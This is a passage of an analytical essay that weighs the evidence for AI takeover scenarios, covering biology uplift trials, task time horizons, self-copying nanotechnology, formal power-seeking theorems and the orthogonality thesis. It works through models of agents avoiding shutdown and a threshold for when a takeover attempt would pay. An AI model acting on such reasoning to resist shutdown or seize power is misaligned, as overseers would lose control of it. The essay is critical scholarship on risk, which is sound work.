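In some extinction scenarios, including *AI 2027*, an AI uses engineered diseases. Without robots of its own, the AI would need people to do the laboratory work, and it would help if unskilled people could do this work by following instructions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI could guide such people in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

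Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

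Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people less likely to succeed. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other measures in the trial were more favourable to AI. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group got further through most procedures. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by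 watching than by reading.

AI helps much more when the work is on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the study had 57 participants, and also lists two smaller laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. AISI says models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions, but that knowledge alone is not enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

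Official summaries can make the evidence sound stronger. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. Hong and colleagues' results for growing cells are at least compatible with a modest version of this claim, but their results for the full sequence of tasks don't support it.

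The models in the trial date from mid-2025 and are now well out of date. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer trial, in which the AI developer Reflection tested its model Beam against another model, Kimi K3. This second trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and participants only wrote plans, which nobody tried in a laboratory. Reflection says it is now running laboratory trials.

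Even a good trial with novices couldn't show how much a capable AI could do. The AI might hire experienced technicians or use automated laboratories, so it might succeed where novices mostly failed. But Hong and colleagues made the task easier by providing an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and did not test whether anyone could obtain these without attracting attention. An AI planning an attack would also have to create a pathogen that could spread widely despite vaccines, quarantine and other public health measures.

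### Long autonomous work

Hacking, persuasion and laboratory work would each be only part of a takeover, which would probably require months of connected effort. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon is not how long the model can work, because AI often finishes a task much faster than a person.

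In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in a test, the test can give only a lower bound on the model's horizon.

AISI has the same difficulty with its own cyber tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited how much text the models could process, which understates their ability but makes results easier to compare over time.

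The trend is clearer than the latest values. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or roughly seven doublings from 16 hours. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months, it would reach that length in a little over two years. But AISI cautions that its trend is not a prediction, and progress on software tasks may not carry over to year-long projects that depend on how other people react.

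A 50% success rate is also low for a plan with many parts. If a plan has ten independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plan will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per stage, it will succeed about 11% of the time. A model can do better if it notices its mistakes and tries again, which is normal in programming. In a conflict, though, a mistake may alert the other side, and the model may not be able to try again.

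### Nanotechnology and other untested routes

Some proponents expect a superintelligence to bypass slow human helpers by inventing new technology. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky describes an AI that orders proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds "diamondoid bacteria". These machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. He calls this a lower bound, meaning a real superintelligence would find something at least as effective.

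The idea of such machines comes largely from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described molecular "assemblers" that could build copies of themselves. His *Nanosystems* (1992) contains detailed calculations for machines made of diamond-like material that put molecules together one at a time.

Copying matters because a single assembler would be too slow. A bacterium contains roughly a hundred billion atoms, so a machine that placed one atom per second would need about 3,000 years to build something that size. If machines could build more machines, their number would grow exponentially, and after 50 doublings one machine would become about a million billion.

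Drexler's calculations don't show that Yudkowsky's scenario is possible. A machine inside a controlled factory can rely on pure materials and a vacuum, but a diamondoid bacterium would have to find its own materials and energy outdoors. Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that molecular factories would not need free-living machines that copy themselves.

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* (2023), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, looked for research behind the scenario. He traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to Yudkowsky. The related research he found was mostly computer simulations, and experimenters had come nowhere near building a working diamondoid machine. He concluded that such technology might be possible but would probably need a lot of experimental work, which an AI would struggle to do quickly or in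 secret.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that ordinary bacteria already copy themselves, even though evolution was limited to weak materials such as proteins. This shows that microscopic self-copying machines are possible, but not that anyone could make them from diamond or that a designer could get the first one right with little testing. A proponent who wants a believable scenario would do better to start with biology, since bacteria already exist and there are at least some measurements in that field.

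Titotal's criticism weakens this scenario more than the general argument, which allows for other technologies. But nanotechnology matters to that argument because it would let an AI replace human workers as well as kill them. Without it, an AI that wanted to survive human extinction would need robots to run power stations, mines and chip factories. None of the tests above measures whether an AI could build such an economy, let alone do so before people intervened.

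| Route | Best evidence | Step still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | GPT-6.2 Astra solved a hardened simulated network in 12 of 12 runs, as Mathur reports | Success against security teams that respond, and keeping control after they notice |
| Persuasion | AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and canvassers by 5.9, as Hackenburg and colleagues found | Getting people who expect manipulation to break important rules |
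| Biology | 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without, as Hong and colleagues found | Creating a catastrophic pathogen, obtaining materials unnoticed and overcoming public health measures |
| Long autonomous work | METR measured a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours | Reliable work for months on plans that opponents try to disrupt |
| Self-copying nanotechnology | Drexler's calculations and later simulations, with no working machine | That such machines are feasible, and that an AI could develop them quickly and secretly |
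| An economy without people | No direct test among those above | Enough robots and factories to replace human labour |

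## Theorems on whether agents with different goals seek power

An AI skilled at hacking, persuasion and long projects would threaten human control only if it used those skills to gain power. People who worry about this rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with different final goals would seek power as a means to achieve them. Few expect anyone to build a machine whose final goal is to rule the world. Since 2015 several researchers have tried to express the argument for instrumental convergence mathematically.

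### From drives to three separate claims

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any purpose would try to keep running, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. These tendencies, which he called drives, are means to the AI's purpose rather than urges like hunger.

Bostrom's 2012 list of instrumental goals is very similar. The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither writer says much about power as such. Later researchers grouped the items under "power" because survival, resources and intelligence all increase what an agent can do.

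Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence contains an inference. It begins with the claim that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Thorstad separates the two claims and adds a stronger one that the case for catastrophe needs:

- Power would be useful for a wide range of goals.
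- A wide range of agents would try to get it.
- They would try to get so much that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money is useful to nearly everyone, and most people try to earn some, but that is very different from seeking it by any means. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. And hardly anyone goes as far as seeking control over all of humanity.

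### States, policies and a measure of power

The best-known theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to clarify a dispute between researchers who expect intelligent machines to seek power and critics, including Pinker, who think this expectation projects human instincts onto machines. Their theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. A Markov decision process has four parts:

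- a finite set of states *S*, which are the situations the agent can be in;
- a finite set of actions *A*;
- a transition function *T*, which gives the probability of each next state and depends only on the current state and action;
- a reward function *R*, which gives each state a number.

A discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

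A policy *π* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value from a starting state *s* is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

*V*<sub>R</sub><sup>π</sup>(*s*, *γ*) = E[*R*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) + *γR*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*R*(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + …], where *s*<sub>0</sub> = *s*

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. *V*<sub>R</sub>* stands for the value of an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

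They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power that a state provides, they take reward functions from some distribution *D*, work out how well an optimal policy would do for each one, and average the results:

POWER<sub>D</sub>(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E<sub>R∼D</sub>[*V*<sub>R</sub>*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front turns a sum of future rewards into a weighted average, so the measure doesn't grow without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

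Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives that state's reward forever and the average reward is 1/2. If the agent can move from a state to any of *n* end states and stay there, that state's power is the expected value of the highest of *n* random rewards, which is *n*/(*n* + 1). Access to three end states gives a power of 0.75, and access to 99 gives 0.99.

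### An agent that can be shut down

Now suppose that an agent can either shut down for good or stay on, which lets it choose any one of *n* other end states and remain there. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the moment it spends choosing makes no difference. The rewards of all *n* + 1 end states, including shutdown, are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Therefore

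P(shutdown is best) = 1/(*n* + 1)

Avoiding shutdown is best in 75% of cases when there are three alternatives to it, and in 99% of cases when there are 99. These percentages hold for any continuous distribution. They match the power scores above only because the rewards there were uniform between 0 and 1.

The agent in this example tends to avoid shutdown even though it has no instinct for survival. Shutdown is only one of many states where it could stay for ever, and an agent with random goals would probably prefer another, just as someone with random tastes would probably not pick one particular city out of a hundred for a holiday. The same reasoning applies to each of the other states where the agent could stay for ever. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room, which would tend not to end up idling at one particular spot in the middle. The robot can still pass through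 that spot on its way somewhere else, but it can't leave shutdown, so to end up anywhere else it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

The paper applies the result to the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

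The general theorems compare parts of an environment. Suppose one room contains a copy of every option in another, with the states renamed, plus some extra options. For most reward functions, an agent that can enter only one of the rooms does at least as well by choosing the one with more options. This is a good answer to the claim that only human instincts could make an agent seek power, because the tendency comes from how many options each choice leaves open.

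### What "most" means

The 99% figure depends on drawing the reward for shutdown from the same distribution as the other rewards, but developers could make shutdown more rewarding. In the table, the other rewards are still uniform between 0 and 1, and the reward for shutdown varies.

| Reward for shutdown | Avoiding shutdown is best, *n* = 3 | Avoiding shutdown is best, *n* = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, like the others | 75% | 99% |
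| 0.9 | 27% | 99.997% |
| 0.999 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A reward of 0.999 reverses the result in both environments. A reward of 0.9 reverses it with three alternatives but has almost no effect with 99, because at least one of the 99 will nearly always have a higher reward. A moderate preference for shutdown might therefore work in a simple test but fail in a world with many more options. A reward that nothing else can exceed works with any number of options.

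Turner and colleagues count rearrangements of rewards so that they don't have to choose a distribution. For example, a reward function might give 10 to shutdown and 1, 2 and 3 to the other three end states. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and avoiding shutdown is best in the other 18, or 75%. The method works for any set of rewards, even when the original function favours shutdown, because most rearrangements give the highest reward to a different state.

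A count of this kind gives every arrangement equal weight, so it is not a probability. Turner and colleagues note that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that specifying one may be hard.

Thorstad makes this his main objection to the theorem. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping these values would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder were also options, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. But the longer list of crimes doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his values didn't come from a random rearrangement.

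A variation on the shutdown example supports him. Suppose developers have a 90% chance of producing an agent that ranks shutdown above everything else, and a 10% chance of producing one with random rewards. Avoiding shutdown is then best in 7.5% of cases with three alternatives and 9.9% with 99, so the extra 96 alternatives make little difference. But if the developers fail in this way, the theorem describes the result well, since almost all of the failures with 99 alternatives favour avoiding shutdown. The theorem doesn't establish how often training fails or whether its failures resemble random rewards.

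Thorstad also points out that the count depends on how the options are described. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three end states outside it, random rewards make a Dreamland state the best one in 97% of cases. If the theorem is a guide to real agents, developers could make most of them harmless by giving them enough options of this kind.

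The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would treat all the states of Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but says it gives up the method of counting states. He seems to be right. A paperclip maximiser would avoid Dreamland, however many states it has, because nobody makes paperclips there. That argument relies on what the agent wants and works for most goals that concern the outside world, but those are only some of the goals counted in the theorem.

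### From optimal policies to trained systems

Real systems are not optimal, and an agent that doesn't know how its environment works may have much less power than the formula gives it. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one policy open to a lottery player is to choose the winning ticket, but a player who doesn't know which ticket that is can't win at will. They also warn that most real tasks involve information the agent can't see, which their model leaves out, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

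*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents act optimally. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Many agents that don't pick the best option are retargetable. Suppose an agent picks at random from the end states whose reward is above some threshold, or from all end states if none is above it. If the rewards are random, each end state still has the same chance of being chosen, so the agent shuts down only 1/(*n* + 1) of the time.

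Turner is more guarded about trained systems. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking for most reward functions "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". That condition may not hold. Developers use rewards to adjust a system during training, and the resulting system may not aim at reward at all. Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that it generally won't. If he is right, a theorem about what most reward functions favour does not directly predict what trained systems will do.

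### Whether power is worth seeking

An agent that would benefit from power may still not find it worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take and he would probably fail.

The shutdown example left out any penalty for resisting. Suppose resisting shutdown takes 0.5 off the agent's reward in whatever end state it chooses afterwards, and rewards are again uniform between 0 and 1. With three alternatives to shutdown, staying on is then best in 27% of cases, down from 75%. With 99 alternatives, the figure falls from 99% to 49%. Access to the other end states is as useful as before, but the gain is often too small to make up for the penalty.

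Some people reply that seeking power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the superintelligence wants. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of such assumptions. His answer works for drawbacks that depend on taste, such as losing a quiet life, but less well for time and effort, because a more capable agent would need less of both.

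The route that gives an agent more power can also be a detour. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go north, which keeps three end states within reach, or north-east, which reaches two of the same three sooner. Going north gives the agent more power, scoring 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the better choice only if the third state is the best one, which happens a third of the time. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about an earlier version of the theory, Turner had admitted that one link he had drawn between power and instrumental convergence was "a bit tautological". The example shows that the finished theory does not make agents seek power by definition.

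Gallow examines Bostrom's list. He assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks which choices they would favour. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires, and having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

The bias against chance arises because the value of a random option is an average of the values of its possible outcomes. If the options are tea, coffee and a coin toss between them, the coin toss has a value halfway between the other two, so it is never the single best option.

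His result about survival doesn't contradict the 99% figure because the two concern different decisions. In the shutdown example, an agent that stays on can choose from all 99 end states. If the end state were picked at random instead, staying on would be worth the average of the 99 rewards, and with rewards drawn from a uniform distribution, shutdown would be better half the time. The agent's advantage comes from controlling what happens next, and many decisions about survival or resources offer little such control.

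When a decision offers more choices later, the biases can conflict. In the online discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow told a reader that more plans begin by seeking power, which makes it likelier that one of them is best, but that these plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. This is a serious problem for predicting a takeover from random desires, because a takeover would open up many options but also be a huge gamble.

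The bias towards keeping one's desires supports Häggström's argument that a paperclip maximiser would protect its goal, but Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject that argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up the goal of making paperclips no longer has that goal, so it isn't neglecting the means to anything it wants.

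An objection on the LessWrong page for *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that an AI may well judge every future state by the values it has now. Such an agent would refuse a pill that made it love staples instead of paperclips, for the reason Häggström gives. An agent that judged each future moment by the values it would have at that moment might take a pill that made its values easy to satisfy. So whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates its future. The objection seems right about an agent that makes long-term plans for the world, because it has to judge the future by some standard before that future arrives.

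In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty. He argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If raising the chance of success by one in a billion were enough, nearly everything would be an instrumental goal, and it would be no surprise that power was one.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that agents seek power by default, and he tries to prove it with fewer assumptions than Turner. His agents face a tree of decisions and chance events. Each plan leads to a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. An agent assigns a utility to every outcome and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility.

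To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, he assumes that every outcome is equally likely to get a high utility, that every combination of utilities is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He then compares positions by the lotteries they make available. The table gives four ways in which position A could provide more power than position B, and what a random agent would do if it had to choose between them.

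| A's advantage over B | Choice of a random agent |
|---|---|
| All of B's lotteries and at least one more | More likely to choose A |
| A wider range of lotteries than B in every direction | Certain to choose A |
| All of B's lotteries and more, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A |
| A wider range in every direction, after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose A |

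This gives some support to Omohundro and Bostrom. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one in which it does nothing. If it survived, it could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have other options too. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and energy may widen the range of available lotteries in every direction, and an agent would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome for that wider range.

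These conditions are very demanding, as Tarsney admits, because almost every real choice closes off some options. For example, resisting shutdown might lead the operators to end a project the agent wanted them to finish.

He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other nine with a chance of 1/9 each. In the other, it can triple the odds of any one outcome, which gives that outcome a chance of 3/12 and the rest 1/12 each.

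An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for nine outcomes and 0 for the tenth, should choose the position that lets it rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, should choose the position that lets it triple the odds of the good outcome, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. Ranking the two positions by power therefore can't predict both choices.

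Tarsney doesn't think defenders of the risk argument need certainty that a superintelligent agent would seek power. He says a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first such agent would be "more than enough to worry about". But that chance applies to real agents only if their goals resemble random ones, and he doesn't claim that they do.

### Enough power to disempower humanity

The theorems show that power, defined as the ability to achieve goals, is useful for a wide range of goals, at least in these models. They also show that many agents with random goals would choose more power when they give up nothing by doing so. None of the theorems shows that these agents would take enough power to disempower humanity.

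Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others. Thorstad adds that resistance to shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try.

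One agent's power need not come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that each would accept any topping the others suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Whether agents conflict depends on whether they want different things and will not give way. Removing people could even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with, a point Thorstad takes from Gallow.

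An older model comes closer to the conclusion that the argument needs. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which the universe consists of regions and an agent can move resources between them. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions. If it is indifferent to the region where people live, it will strip that region whenever it can use the resources better elsewhere. If it does care about the region, but the best and worst states there differ by at most *c* in utility, it will still strip the region whenever doing so gains it more than *c* elsewhere.

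This is a real result about taking things from people, but the conclusion depends on the utilities the modeller chooses. Thorstad observes that designers could give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's answer is that the agent still wouldn't leave people alone. In their example, it would fill the human region with whatever it valued, which they think is unlikely to be what people want. That may be true, but it depends on how well developers can specify human values, which the theorem doesn't address.

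The case for power-seeking is stronger when an agent could gain near-total control. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would get nearly the highest utility possible, whatever its goals were. Tarsney therefore expects most agents of the kind he models to find such power tempting, unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides.

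Suppose a successful takeover would give an agent a utility of 0.99 and a failed one would give it 0. If the agent expects a utility of *u* from cooperating with people, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than *u*/0.99. That threshold is about 96% for an agent that expects 0.95 from cooperation, but just over 2% for one that expects only 0.02 because people would never let it have what it wants.

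As with Bostrom's claim about resources, the goal premise here depends partly on the power premise, because an agent's power affects its chance of success. Tarsney thinks that in a world like the present one, where even the strongest individuals have many rivals and seeking power is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what AI agents will do. The expected benefit of cooperation depends on the agent's goals. An agent that wanted to cure diseases or run a profitable company might get most of what it wanted by working with people, while one that wanted to turn the Earth into paperclips would get almost nothing.

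## Arguments about whether an AI's goals would diverge from ours

An AI whose goals largely agreed with ours would have little reason to fight people for power, so the case for catastrophe needs a reason to expect its goals to differ from ours. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can't provide that reason by itself, because it is about which agents could exist, not which ones developers are likely to build.

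### From possible to probable

Stuart Armstrong defends a version of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Even if he is right, we can't infer from this how likely a bad goal is. A locksmith can cut a key to almost any shape, and very few would open your front door, but the key you get will probably work because the locksmith copies one that does.

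*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI often conflate three claims: that AI with harmful goals is possible, that there is a substantial chance of it, and that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, which would make harmful goals nearly certain. In one poll it describes, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. The samples are tiny and the wording may have mattered a lot, but people do seem to confuse these claims.

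In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney draws the more careful conclusion that great intelligence doesn't guarantee that a system will care about human welfare or dislike power. So before releasing such a system, we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. This is a good reason for caution, but being less than 99.9% sure that a system is safe is very different from expecting it to be dangerous.

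To show that disaster is likely, a proponent has to add at least four claims:

- A superintelligence would keep its goals after thinking about them.
- Training would probably give it goals that its developers did not intend.
- The difference would be large enough to be disastrous for people.
- It would have goals in the first place, in a sense that makes it look for new ways to achieve them.

Intelligence and goals might also be correlated in practice, even if every combination is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests several ways this could happen. Nearly all developers want AI that is compatible with human life, so most AI may turn out that way if it isn't much harder to build. Or a system might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. According to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Peter Railton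 suggests something similar, partly because of evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. These are also only possibilities, so they don't show that AI will be safe.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of organisms, but their values are not always kind. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. Even if learning always depends on some set of values, an AI's learning could depend on values very different from ours.

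### Whether a superintelligence would think better of its goals

People sometimes decide that their goals are bad and change them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a superintelligence should be able to do the same, and that the risk argument leaves this out because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The power premise needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving any given goal. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

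Müller and Cannon consider reading "intelligence" as instrumental intelligence in both premises. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence but no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about that world and work out, for example, that it could win more often if it had more electricity. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may decide to lose one battle in order to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that could reason this broadly would not also question its goal.

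Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary Go program with superhuman ability. Defenders of the risk argument expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they don't seem to expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit on its reasoning is arbitrary.

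Häggström replies that the program could certainly consider the thought that something is more important than winning at Go, but might not accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "more important" means "more useful for winning at Go", the claim that something is more important than winning is also false. If it means something else, such as "better for the total of pleasure minus suffering", the program could accept the claim and carry on as before, because that total isn't part of its goal.

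Dung makes the same distinction between understanding morality and caring about it. A superintelligence might answer every moral question correctly, but if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would normally have no reason to act on those answers. This seems a good reply to the charge of equivocation. A proponent can mean general intelligence by "intelligence" in both premises, as long as they also claim that a generally intelligent agent could examine its goal and keep it.

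That extra claim is most convincing for an agent with one fixed goal. People who change their goals after reflection usually appeal to something else they already care about. Someone who gives up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse probably cared about animals beforehand. An agent with several conflicting goals can appeal to one when reconsidering another, but the paperclip maximiser has only one goal. Bostrom himself notes that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

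Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they don't clearly know what they want. AI systems that learn from human writing may be just as confused. If so, Müller and Cannon are right that we can't assume the systems' goals will stay fixed, though reflection could make those goals worse as well as better.

### The part played by moral realism

Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if morality could motivate any sufficiently intelligent agent, whatever it wanted before. He says this would require three things to be true:

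- There are objective moral truths, a view called moral realism.
- A sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them.
- An agent that knew them would have to act on them, a view called moral internalism.

He calls this combination a "tall order". But he admits that his argument about the paperclip maximiser is slightly circular here, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of that kind, which the combination would make impossible.

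Philosophers disagree about these views. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. From these figures alone, the share who favour both could be from 6% to 41%. It is probably towards the lower end, since Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

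Dung argues that even this combination would not protect us. Strong internalists say that anyone who sincerely judges an action wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. If someone says that killing is wrong and then kills without hesitation, internalists conclude that the person wasn't making a genuine moral judgement. They would say the same of a superintelligence that agreed killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but describing the machine this way would not change what it could do.

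This is a strong objection to relying on internalism as philosophers usually understand it. Someone could still make the psychological claim that really understanding suffering makes any mind want to prevent it, but that claim would need evidence from minds quite unlike ours.

Moral truth might not favour human survival. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if the true morality required us to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it might turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used for pleasure.

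Uncertainty about moral realism should therefore lower an estimate of the risk, but not necessarily by much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if intelligence doesn't lead to morality, and a 20% chance that it does lead to a morality that protects people. Their overall estimate falls from 10% to 8%.

Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to a suggestion from Armstrong. As agents become more intelligent and revise their goals, they might settle on one of a limited number of stable goals. Developers would then have less freedom to choose a system's goals than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they could still try to start the system close to one of the better stable goals.

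### What evolution shows about training

Even if a superintelligence would keep whatever goals it had, proponents need a reason to expect bad ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet it produced people who use contraception. Most people now live in countries where women have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children, on average, that would keep the population steady. Similarly, a training process that selects for one goal might produce an AI that pursues another.

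*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* calls their case "more of an extended metaphor than an argument". That is a little unfair, because people are a real counterexample to the idea that a selection process always produces agents who pursue whatever it selects for. But a single counterexample doesn't show how often selection produces agents who pursue something else.

Evolution also differs from training in important ways. Selection changes genes, which influence how a brain develops but don't specify its contents. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the genome has about 3 billion letters, or one for roughly every 30,000 connections. Training adjusts the connections of an artificial network directly. Another difference is that nobody in the Stone Age had the concept of a gene, so nobody could have made spreading genes their goal. A language model learns about human welfare from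 the text it reads, so training could in principle make human welfare its goal. Finally, developers can inspect the result and try again with a particular aim in mind, which natural selection can't do.

These differences suggest that training should be better than evolution at producing an intended goal. But the analogy is more worrying as a guide to what happens when new options appear. For most of human history, wanting sex and caring for children led to offspring reliably enough. The gap between what people wanted and what selection favoured grew much wider when technology gave them new options. A superintelligence would probably have many options that no system had during training, so its goals might lead to unexpected behaviour for the same reason.

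But the gap is not complete, even in humans. Most people still want children and love the ones they have, and there are now about eight billion people. So the analogy supports the claim that goals can drift from their original target much more strongly than the claim that nothing of the target will remain.

### Counting the possible goals

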